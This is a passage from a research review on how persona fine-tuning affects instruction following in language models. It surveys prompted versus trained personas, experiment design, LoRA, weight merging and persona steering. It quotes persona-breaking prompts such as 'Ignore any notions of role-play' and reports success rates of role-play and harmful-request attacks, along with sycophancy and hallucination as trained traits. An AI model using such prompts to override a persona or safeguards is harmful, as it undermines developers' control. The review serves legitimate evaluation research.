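| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 → 47 | 9 → 30 | 83 → 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81 → 73 | 16 → 32 | 47 → 79 |

The agenda works somewhat like a standing instruction, and GPT-OSS was the only model that fine-tuning clearly helped to cover it. The increase in votes may come from imitating the training transcripts, which contain many motions and votes, rather than from following instructions. A better instruction sometimes helped more than training. Without fine-tuning, Llama's agenda coverage rose from 47% to 95% when the prompt gave times for the agenda items and told speakers to state the time and current item before each utterance.

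### Telling the model to drop the act

Another way to test a persona's strength is to ask the model to abandon it. Maiya and colleagues did this with their 11 trained characters by adding one of eight instructions, such as "Ignore any notions of role-play", to each request. They then used a classifier to identify the character from the reply. Prompted characters often reverted to the ordinary assistant, while trained characters were the most recognisable on average.

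In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model then answered the follow-up "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the final round of training on the model's reflections and conversations with itself, the scores were 0.66 to 0.84. The trained models could therefore stay in character after an out-of-character reply, at least for one turn.

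Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general ability, except with the deliberately malicious character. Their results broadly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the one devoted to human flourishing. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than ten points with both. All the benchmarks compared the probabilities the model assigned to given answers, so they could miss damage to its written replies. After the factual training in Shi, Kou and Zhou's study, MMLU scores measured this way stayed within three points of the original, while scores on tests with written answers fell by 35 points on average.

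*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim et al., 2026) reached a different conclusion about prompts. It scored personas from 0 to 1 on two scales. *Adoption depth* measures whether the model claims to be the character and keeps doing so under pressure, including when asked to step out of character. *Value drift* mostly measures whether the persona makes the model's answers more harmful. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain.

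| How the model took on the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning tied to special tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 32 examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The longer prompt also told the model to answer all later questions in character. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 still called itself Voldemort but changed its other answers much less. A model can therefore adopt an identity without much of the behaviour that goes with it.

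One commenter on the post was sceptical, because Maiya and colleagues had found that trained personas held up much better than prompted ones against prompts meant to break the character. The commenter asked whether larger models are better at following system prompts. That is plausible, since Maiya and colleagues' largest model had only eight billion parameters, while Berczi and colleagues found the same strong effect of prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. The training also differed, and Maiya and colleagues' method might have given GPT-4.1 a deeper persona than the fine-tuning in the table did.

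The two results are compatible if prompts work well on large, permissive models and careful training works well on small ones. Neither study settles whether a trained or a prompted persona would last longer, because Maiya and colleagues tested at most two turns and the longest exchange in Personascope had nine.

### Freed from reminders or deaf to new instructions?

A steadier persona could let developers do without long persona prompts and reminders. There is good evidence that a trained persona needs less prompt text. In Merrill and Srivastava's tests without action labels, a classifier attributed 29% of the untrained models' lines to the intended speaker when the models had a full prompt, and 8% when they had no prompt. The fine-tuned models reached 29% with no prompt. In the tests with labels, removing a set of statistics about the speaker's habits from the prompt raised the fine-tuned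 models' rate from 64% to 89%.

A trained persona should also be less vulnerable to changes in the prompt, because it is in the weights rather than the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when a persona is no longer in the system prompt but remains visible in the conversation. Whether the model keeps the identity then depends on the later exchanges.

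But a shorter prompt doesn't necessarily make the model better at its task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a prompted persona slightly weakened instruction following at first, and that this cost shrank as the persona faded. If a trained persona has the same cost $C$ but doesn't fade, the score after $k$ rounds is

$$A(k) = B(k) - C$$

where $B(k)$ is the score without a persona. In the earlier invented example, where the score without a persona fell from 28% to 25% and the prompted persona stayed at 24%, a trained persona with a constant cost of four points would fall from 24% to 21%. It would decline faster than the prompted persona, but no faster than the model without one. The cost could also be smaller if it came from the length of the persona prompt rather than the character. None of the studies measures this.

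Alternatively, a steady persona may resist instructions to change. Abdulhai and colleagues' reward could teach this resistance directly. In one of their examples, a therapy patient who hides his feelings admits, after several questions, that he is afraid of being exposed. The judge marked this reply as inconsistent, although opening up is a reasonable response to therapy. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes in tone. A judge rated the trained patient's adaptivity at only 40%, but there is no rating of the original model for comparison.

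Maiya and colleagues' tests are harder to interpret. In one prompt, they ask the model to respond in a way that "feels true to your real identity". If training has made the model sarcastic by default, a sarcastic reply arguably follows that instruction. An instruction such as "Do not use sarcasm from now on" would test more clearly whether the model follows instructions.

The default assistant is also a trained persona, and there is some evidence that it resists prompted ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 took on Voldemort much less fully than the other models in Personascope, with a depth of 0.35 compared with 0.96 for Llama. It seldom refused outright and mostly kept its usual manner. Claude also took on the scientist Marie Curie only shallowly, so safety training against playing villains may not fully explain the result. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character training may be partly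 responsible, though they did not test this.

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes similar resistance in other models to the training that makes them helpful assistants. Its method compares a model's predictions under the desired system prompt with those under a default one, then amplifies the difference. This raised IFEval scores by up to 8.5 points without further training, so the models could follow some instructions they normally neglected. That result is consistent with trained habits overriding instructions, but it doesn't show that the assistant persona caused the neglect.

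A trained persona can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models with no system prompt talked to a simulated user. Their internal activity moved away from its usual assistant pattern in some conversations, most of all those about therapy and philosophy. So the same persona can resist an explicit request to change and still shift with the subject.

Training can also make a model more responsive. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote the user messages in existing conversations in many different voices and generated new replies to match. Models trained on these conversations adapted their style more closely to the user without being told to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that violations of character instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% during the development of Meta's character chatbots. The developers mixed general instruction data into the training, so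 the improvement can't be credited to character training alone, but it shows that a model can learn to play characters and get better at following instructions at the same time.

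## What experiment would isolate the effect of persona fine-tuning?

To isolate the effect of tone training, a researcher could test four versions of one model early and late in the same scripted conversations: the original, a copy fine-tuned without a change of tone, a copy fine-tuned for the tone, and the original with the persona in its system prompt. The main result is how much more instruction following declines in the tone-tuned copy than in the other fine-tuned copy. Detecting an extra decline of 10 percentage points requires about 545 independent conversations for each model at each test point.

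### Four versions of one model

The researcher starts with a finished chat model and a set of ordinary conversations. Another model rewrites every example reply twice, once in a warm tone and once in the reply's original tone, keeping the facts, layout and approximate length. The researcher then fine-tunes one copy of the chat model on the warm replies and another, the neutral-tone control, on the neutral ones, with identical training settings. Rewriting both sets removes an imbalance in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, who did not rewrite the neutral replies.

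The version with a persona prompt tests whether a developer could get the tone without training. The other three versions receive a neutral system prompt of the same length. Every system prompt also contains one standing instruction, such as "Answer in exactly three bullet points."

The user's messages follow scripts that never repeat the rule. For the early test, the model answers a test question at turn 1. For the late test, it answers the same question at turn 50, after 49 scripted exchanges. Reusing the question keeps its difficulty constant.

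### The extra decline due to tone

If $T$ is the tone-tuned model's adherence and $C$ is the control's, the extra decline due to tone is

$$D = (T_{\text{early}} - T_{\text{late}}) - (C_{\text{early}} - C_{\text{late}})$$

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Early | Late | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 80% | 12 |
| Neutral-tone control | 85% | 73% | 12 |
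| Tone-tuned model | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| Original with persona prompt | 88% | 79% | 9 |

Fine-tuning lowers the starting score by 7 points, and the warm tone lowers it by 1 more. The control then declines no faster than the original model, while the tone-tuned model loses 10 points more than the control, so $D$ is 10. A developer without the control would attribute the whole 8-point starting loss to warmth, and one who used the control but tested only at the start would conclude that warmth was almost harmless.

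Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. They usually take the first measurement before the treatment, but here both measurements come after training. $D$ therefore measures only the faster decline, and the researcher has to report the loss in instruction following at the first measurement separately.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

An extra decline of 10 points in the share of replies that obey the rule doesn't necessarily mean that an underlying tendency to obey weakened faster. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a memory experiment. Recall falls by 30 points after weak learning and by 16 after thorough learning, although the underlying memories have faded equally. The drops differ because recall is not a linear function of memory strength.

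A common alternative scale is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. In the invented example, the control falls from 1.73 to 0.99 and the tone-tuned model from 1.66 to 0.49. The extra decline is about 0.43, so the tone-tuned model declined faster on both scales.

When compliance is near 100%, percentage points and log-odds can give opposite results about which model declined more. Suppose a control's compliance falls from 98% to 94% and a tuned model's from 90% to 80%. The tuned model loses 6 more percentage points than the control, but the control's failure rate triples while the tuned model's only doubles. In log-odds, the control falls by 1.14 and the tuned model by 0.81, so the control declines more. An operator who cares about the number of bad replies should use percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether training weakened instruction following should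 report both scales.

The design can reduce this problem. According to the sample-size tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, an interaction (here, the extra decline) may come from the choice of scale if it is smaller than both main effects. The invented result narrowly fails this test. A new scale would remove the extra decline only if it treated the one point between 84% and 85% as equal to the 11 points between 62% and 73%.

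If both models started at exactly 85%, the extra decline would remain on any scale that preserved the order of the scores. The researcher could therefore run a pilot and choose rules that the two models follow equally often at turn 1. The main experiment should use new conversations, because the models' scores on some rules will have matched in the pilot by luck.

### Three kinds of instruction

The rules should include some unrelated to the tone, some that conflict with it and some that require it. Each kind includes rules that a program can check.

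| Standing instruction | Relation to a warm tone | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in exactly three bullet points" | Unrelated | Count the bullet points |
| "Use no exclamation marks" | In conflict | Search for exclamation marks |
| "Thank the user in every reply" | Asks for it | Search for "thank" |

Only an extra decline on unrelated rules would be good evidence of a general weakening. For the other two kinds of rule, the researcher should also run each model without the rule to measure its default behaviour.

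The researcher should calculate $D$ separately for each kind. Extra declines of 0, 35 and −5 points have the same average as extra declines of 10 points on every kind, but only the second pattern shows a general loss.

### How many conversations?

*Power* is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. The version for $D$ adds up the random variation in all four groups, $p(1-p)$ for each:

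$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.128 + 0.197 + 0.134 + 0.236)}{0.10^2} \approx 545$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With only 200 conversations per group, the power to detect a real 10-point effect is about 40%, and the 95% confidence interval extends almost 12 points either side of the estimate. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many conversations.

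Standard sample-size calculators give a misleadingly low number. The one in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, is for the gap between two proportions. Detecting a 10-point gap between 73% and 63% takes only about 340 conversations per group, because that comparison has two sources of noise instead of four. Detecting the extra decline of 0.43 in log-odds with 80% power takes about 1,050 conversations per group.

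Using the same scripts for both models and testing each conversation early and late usually reduces the number of scripts needed. If all four results from a script correlate at 0.5, about 270 scripts are enough. In a similar example, Miller says a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.

Scoring more replies from the same conversation adds less information than the number of replies suggests. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the variance with 13 repetitions of each task was 2.4 to 12.4 times what it would have been with 13 independent results. At worst, the 13 repetitions gave barely more information than one result. The analysis should therefore treat the script, not the reply, as the independent unit.

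Results from even thousands of conversations apply only to the specific models tested. Retraining a model with the same recipe but a different *random seed*, which changes details such as the order of the examples, produces a slightly different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the spread between such runs was about twice the usual sampling error. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found a significant difference between two training-set sizes, but it disappeared when the models were retrained with three new seeds.

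Suppose each model's decline varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one tuned model and one control, the standard error of $D$ can't fall below 5.7 points, however many conversations the researcher runs. Five seeds of each lower that minimum to 2.5 points.

Four versions of the model also allow six pairwise comparisons, and testing them all raises the chance of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models, and uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. The researcher should name one main result in advance, ideally $D$ for unrelated rules, and correct the other tests for multiple comparisons.

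### Swapping the histories

If the tuned model's instruction following declines faster than the control's, the cause could be its changed weights or the replies it has already written. Because both models receive the same user messages, the researcher can separate these causes by swapping the transcripts before the late test, so that each model continues from the other's replies.

| Late adherence (invented) | History written by the control | History written by the tuned model |
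|---|---|---|
| Control's weights | 73% | 66% |
| Tuned model's weights | 70% | 62% |

Late in the conversation, the two models' scores with their own histories differ by 11 points. Changing the history lowers adherence by an average of 7.5 points (7 or 8, depending on the weights). Changing the weights lowers it by an average of 3.5 points (3 or 4, depending on the history), of which 1 point was already present at turn 1. Given this result, a developer could close most of the gap by correcting or summarising earlier replies. If the weights accounted for most of the gap, the developer would need to change the training.

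Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, ran a similar swap between different models working as agents on shopping, travel and search tasks. They measure how far a model moves from its own usual behaviour, $v_Y$, towards that of the model that wrote the history, $v_X$:

$$\pi = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

Here $v_{X \to Y}$ is model Y's behaviour when it continues from X's history. A ratio of 0 means the history made no difference, and 1 means Y behaves like X. In the invented example, the control's history moves the tuned model 73% of the way towards the control's behaviour, since $(70-62)/(73-62)$ is 0.73.

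In the shopping task, a 27-billion-parameter model normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than a 4-billion-parameter model. When given the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. Choi and colleagues compared models with different abilities, not two versions of one model, so tone training may not produce a shift of the same size.

Deleting the earlier replies is a less precise test than swapping them. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) deleted them on 48 mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 69% to 90%, but the input also became much shorter. A swap keeps full replies in place but still changes everything about them, including their mistakes, warmth and length. To isolate the effect of the mistakes, the researcher could correct the rule-breaking replies in the tuned model's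 transcript without changing their tone.

The researcher also has to generate the unswapped answers again. If the researcher swapped histories only where the tuned model had failed, some answers would improve on a second attempt whatever the history. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded user messages while replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged." It ran 60 of its single-reply edits three times, at a setting meant to minimise randomness, and only 43 had the same kind of effect each time. In a subset of its tests, it accounted for this variation by comparing edited conversations with unedited replays.

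The swap is worth repeating for each kind of rule. When *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held the question fixed and varied what came before it, models tended to repeat earlier refusals and flattery, but factual errors carried over much less. Copied exclamation marks and miscounted bullet points may likewise persist to different degrees.

### Length, constraints and topics

Warm replies may be longer or shorter than neutral ones. If each is 60 words longer, the tuned model has 2,940 extra words in its history by turn 50. A word limit in the system prompt would prevent this but add another instruction. Matching warm and neutral training replies for length is better, although it doesn't guarantee that the models' own replies will be equally long.

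Besides comparing the models after the same number of turns, the researcher can compare them after the same number of tokens. Statistically adjusting for length answers a narrower question, because it leaves out any harm that tone training does by making replies longer. All conversations should fit within the context window, so that the software never drops the rule.

A reply's length may matter less than its content. In 264 conversations, Li, Li and colleagues replaced replies with either a single "Acknowledged." or enough repetitions of it to match the original reply's word count. Average scores rose by 0.069 and 0.068, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. But these conversations revealed a task piece by piece, so the result may not hold for standing instructions.

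Each conversation should contain only one rule besides the persona or neutral prompt, since extra rules make a complete pass less likely. The neutral prompt should match the persona prompt in number of instructions as well as length. The scripts should change topic at the same points for every model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that shifts between unrelated tasks may explain why answers got worse late in their task conversations. Keeping half the scripts to a single topic would show whether the extra decline depends on such shifts.

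### Judges that react to tone

Programs should score as many rules as possible, because tone can influence a model judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) had model judges choose between two answers before and after one of them was rewritten. The 2026 chat models among the judges hardly reacted to the order of the answers, but an emotional tone still changed their verdicts. Some rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

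Layout also affects judges' preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two human annotators preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

Calculating $D$ doesn't remove such errors. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of the warm replies that obey the rule and makes no other mistakes. The tuned model's scores of 84% and 62% then appear as 75.6% and 55.8%. The starting loss due to tone appears to be 9.4 points instead of 1, and $D$ falls from 10 to 7.8.

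A fading tone causes a larger error. If the model has stopped sounding warm by turn 50, the judge no longer penalises it there, and the measured scores are 75.6% and 62%. $D$ is then only 1.6 points, so the faster decline barely shows in the results. Where a rule needs a model judge, human raters should therefore check a sample of replies from every model at both test points, without knowing which model wrote each one.

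## Can persona and competence be trained separately?

Developers can give a model a persona, or hold it to one, with little measured loss of ability, but no method tested so far clearly changes the persona and nothing else. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a small Llama model from learning to make up facts. Their method barely reduced the fabrication and hardly changed the model's score on a knowledge test. Its largest effect, which the knowledge test did not detect, was to cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 61% to 22%.

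Most of the studies in this section vary how a model acquires a persona or habit. The few that also vary context length don't train a tone. The studies can therefore suggest ways to prevent instruction following from declining faster in long conversations, but they can't show whether tone training causes that faster decline.

### Three meanings of "separately"

The claim that persona and competence are separable can mean three things:

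- *No measurable loss*: the model scores as well on tests of ability after learning the tone as it did before.
- *Separate places*: tone and ability depend on different weights, or on different directions in the model's internal activity.
- *Independent control*: a developer can turn the tone up, down or off without changing anything else.

Evidence of equal test scores, separate locations in the model, or independent control is weak evidence for the other two. Scores can stay equal even if training changes something the tests don't cover, or makes two changes that cancel out, as when a developer mixes general instructions into the persona data. Separate locations don't guarantee equal scores, because each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before it. If one training run changes only layer 10 and another changes only layer 11, they share no weights, but layer 11 may still mishandle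 the altered output of layer 10. Being able to switch off a LoRA adapter doesn't give independent control either, because removing it removes the tone and all the adapter's side effects together.

### Limiting the update

The simplest precaution is to change less of the model during training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Biderman and colleagues, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA generally learned less of the new subject but kept more of their other abilities.

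The same pattern appeared when Shi, Kou and Zhou trained models on facts. With LoRA, their models lost about 2.7 points on the general tests for each point they gained on the new questions, compared with 1.8 with standard fine-tuning. LoRA may have done less damage mainly because the models learned less with it.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) got a worse result in a newer test, *Don't Lose Focus*, which used LoRA as a baseline for another method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B towards four behaviours, such as seeking power and answering truthfully. Averaged over the four, the model's IFBench score fell from 26.2% to 16.8% and its GSM8K score from 75.2% to 29.0%. General ability fell further as the training data grew. The result shows that training a small adapter can greatly reduce a model's instruction-following and maths scores. It doesn't show whether LoRA was gentler than full fine-tuning,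 because they didn't run full fine-tuning or a neutral control.

One reason is that LoRA limits the rank of a change, which is different from its size or reach. The smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, adds

$$b\,(a^\top x)$$

to a layer's output for the input $x$. The addition always points in the direction $b$, and its size depends on how far $x$ points along $a$. If all requests have something in common along $a$, the adapter shifts every reply towards $b$. A uniform tone is roughly this kind of shift, and so is a habit of writing short paragraphs. A low rank may therefore be enough to learn a tone and still offer little protection against habits that come with it. The experiment by Palit and colleagues points the same way, since they recovered most of the lost facts by removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix.

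### Training on the model's own replies

Another approach is to train the model on replies it already tends to write. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this is why reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT. A model can learn a new task through many different changes, and reinforcement learning on its own replies tends to find one that keeps it close to the original, as measured by KL divergence on that task.

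A simplified case shows both the appeal and the limit. Suppose a judge accepts only warm replies, and the original model writes an acceptable reply with probability $a$. The closest model that always passes is the original restricted to its own acceptable replies. Each of those becomes $1/a$ times as likely, so the divergence from the original is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_0) = \ln\frac{1}{a}$$

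In an invented example, 20% of the original model's replies are warm, so training it to give only warm replies produces a divergence of 1.6 from the original. The new model follows a rule as often as the original does in its warm replies. If the original follows a three-bullet rule in 90% of all replies but only 80% of warm ones, training for warmth alone lowers adherence to 80%. If the judge also requires the three bullet points, it accepts only 16% of the original's replies. The divergence then rises only to 1.8, and every reply from the new model follows the rule.

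Real training won't match this ideal exactly, and a model rewarded for obeying one rule may still neglect others. But the calculation suggests a check that takes little compute. Before any training, developers can sample the original model's replies and measure how often the warm ones break the rules.

The approach fails when the model almost never produces the persona unprompted, because the judge then has almost nothing to accept. A developer can prompt for the persona first and train on the prompted replies without the prompt, but this also copies the prompt's side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a prompt for warmth lowered accuracy, most of all when users stated false beliefs. Staying close to the original model can reduce forgetting, but it can't prevent any loss of accuracy caused by the warmth itself.

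There is little direct evidence on whether persona can be trained separately from competence. In one experiment, multi-turn reinforcement learning for consistency kept overall answer quality within about a point of the original model's. In another, replaying the original model's own answers during training preserved its abilities better than replaying answers from a public dataset. Neither experiment trained the same tone both ways and compared the models on checkable instructions.

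### Adding and subtracting weights

If a persona were a separable part of the weights, a developer could calculate it once and add it to other models. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tried this with the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 dialogues for a high level of each trait and 10,000 for a low level. The *personality vector* $\phi$ is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and merging adds a scaled copy to a model:

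$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\phi$$

The scale $\alpha$ controlled the strength of a single trait. It correlated above 0.9 with the model's score on a personality interview, and AlpacaEval scores stayed about the same for scales from 0.1 to 2.0. This supports the claim that adjusting one trait at a time causes no measurable loss, though AlpacaEval is only a rough test of instruction following.

Combining traits was harder. With all five merged, the average correlation fell to about 0.58, and AlpacaEval scores dropped when the five scales added up to more than 2.0. Randomly dropping some of the changes and enlarging the rest raised the correlation to 0.65. A simple prompt with adjectives for each trait reached 0.83.

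Subtracting a trait vector is a stricter test of whether the trait is stored separately. If the vector held only its trait, subtracting the "low extraversion" vector should make the model more extraverted. The table gives Llama's interview scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Original | After subtracting "high" | After subtracting "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
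| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait score, but their figures show that it fell for all five traits. The likely explanation, which they give themselves, is that every vector also contains general conversational habits. After a subtraction, the models tended to default to disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which score low on any trait.

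The similarity of the vectors gives an idea of how large this common part is. Write the high and low vectors of a trait as $s + d$ and $s - d$, where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is the difference in personality. If they have equal lengths, the shared part makes up

$$\frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |d|^2} = \frac{1 + \cos}{2}$$

of each vector's squared length, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between them. Sun and colleagues report similarities above 0.3 across their ten vectors. If that includes the opposite pairs, at least 65% of a "personality" vector is something that its opposite also contains. Half the difference between the two vectors is $d$ alone, so adding that instead should give a cleaner control. It would serve the same purpose as the neutral-tone control in a training experiment.

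Sun and colleagues also looked for signs that personality and competence are separate in the model's internal activity. The personality-trained models' activity diverged from the original's in the deeper layers on personality questions, but hardly differed on mathematics problems. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered the models' internal states on the same input, not the accuracy of their solutions.

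### Why separate weights can still interfere

Research on merging other skills gives further reason for caution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews the best-known results, from 2023. Adding two sets of weight changes kept 98.9% of specialised performance on average and adding eight kept 91.2%, whereas one model trained on all eight tasks together kept 99.4%. The usual explanation for the good results is that the changes are nearly orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions, but this was speculation in the original research and was never tested there.

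A merged model can behave badly even when the weight changes being merged are nearly orthogonal. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combined a reasoning model with an instruction-following one. Their weight changes were nearly orthogonal, but simple merging could still stop the model from writing the marker that ends its reasoning, so the method adds a constraint to protect the format. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) traces another failure, in merged LoRA adapters, to conflicts in the final layers.

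Fine-tuning for almost any task also trains instruction following a little, which makes that ability especially vulnerable when weight changes from several tasks are added together. According to *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025), each task's weight change includes an instruction-following part, so adding several changes counts that part several times. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to the layers where a change most resembles general instruction training. A tone vector made from ordinary chat data would probably have the same problem.

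*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) used IFEval to measure instruction following after merging agents trained for different tasks. On a three-billion-parameter Llama, every merging method lowered the score. The paper's own method lowered it least, and seems to have improved instruction following on a larger Qwen model. The result therefore depends on the model and the method, so a developer would have to run IFEval on each merged version.

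### Steering during training

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey, works with a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. A *persona vector* is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait. Subtracting the vector while the model writes weakens the trait. In *preventative steering*, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

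Preventative steering adds a vector to the model during training. SFT changes the weights most where the example replies are unlikely, so if the vector already makes the model sycophantic, sycophantic examples become more likely and change the weights less. Once the vector is removed, the model should be less sycophantic than one trained normally. A developer could try this with warmth by adding a sycophancy vector while training on warm replies.

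Tang and colleagues tested what else the method changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination (stating made-up facts) and varied the strength of the vector from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for hallucination. The models trained without steering all had trait scores of 89% or higher.

| Model | Hallucination score with full steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, full steering |
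|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Changing the vector's strength shifted MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points and left the replies coherent, so by those measures persona and competence appear separable. But the vector affected refusals far more than the trait it was supposed to control.

This side effect was welcome, and some of it may have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data seem to have weakened. With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and less predictable. On Llama, steering cut sycophancy to 28%, while successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test and unsafe answers fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise, but the drops of 39 to 85 points on hallucination are too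 large and consistent to be noise. Neither MMLU nor coherence measures whether a model follows instructions, so side effects on format rules could also go unnoticed.

### Capping persona drift

*The Assistant Axis* offers the strongest evidence that acting on a persona can leave instruction following intact. The axis is a direction $v$ that runs from the average activity of a model playing various characters to its average activity as the ordinary assistant. *Activation capping* sets a minimum, $\tau$, for how far the activations $h$ must point towards the assistant:

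$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum is 5 and the current value $\langle h, v\rangle$ is 3, the formula adds $2v$, which raises the value to 5. If the value is 7, nothing changes. The best settings applied the cap to eight of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80.

Capping cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, while scores on IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench (a test of emotional intelligence) stayed about the same. The steady scores are more impressive because the cap was close to the average value for an ordinary assistant reply, so it probably affected many ordinary replies too. But the scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several layer ranges and thresholds and chose the combination that did best on these same tests.

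The result has limited bearing on tone training because capping holds a model to its existing persona rather than adding a new one. If a developer had trained a theatrical character, the cap would counteract it. A custom persona would need its own axis, and its effect on IFEval could be different.

Capping may also address a different problem from instruction drift. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The persona therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. A cap protects against sudden persona shifts when the subject changes, as well as gradual ones. But the IFEval prompts were single requests, so they don't show whether a capped model keeps following a bullet-point rule for fifty turns.

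In the same study, the main directions that distinguish one character from another explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chats, which gives a rough idea of how much of the model's activity concerns persona. The rest reflects content, wording and other things. This doesn't show that persona and competence occupy separate parts of the model, because a direction that varies with persona can also affect the task.

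The axis differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated it for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate calculations of the English axis had a similarity of 0.97. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state was already below the English cap. A company that set the cap in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in every other language, most of all in those with little training text. Yoo and colleagues didn't test whether this makes the answers worse, but a method that acts when the persona hasn't drifted doesn't provide independent control.

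### Steering and long contexts

Luo and colleagues studied why steering often damages ability. They worked with *query steering*, which changes how an attention head chooses the earlier tokens to draw on. The head compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector $k_j$ for each earlier token $j$. Adding a steering vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$ to the query changes token $j$'s score by

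$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\,\langle r, k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. If every score rose by the same amount, the attention weights would stay the same. Query steering therefore works only by moving attention from some tokens to others, and it can move attention away from tokens that the task needs. In one example, a steered model claimed that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

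The SKOP method identifies the few tokens that receive most of a head's attention on ordinary tasks. It then removes the parts of the steering vector that would shift attention from those tokens to the rest, but only in the 20% of heads where the risk is greatest. The table compares the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A model judge scored power-seeking from 1 to 4.

| Method | Power-seeking | IFBench | GSM8K |
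|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.83 | 26.2% | 75.2% |
| LoRA | 2.31 | 16.8% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary query steering | 2.55 | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 25.0% | 66.6% |

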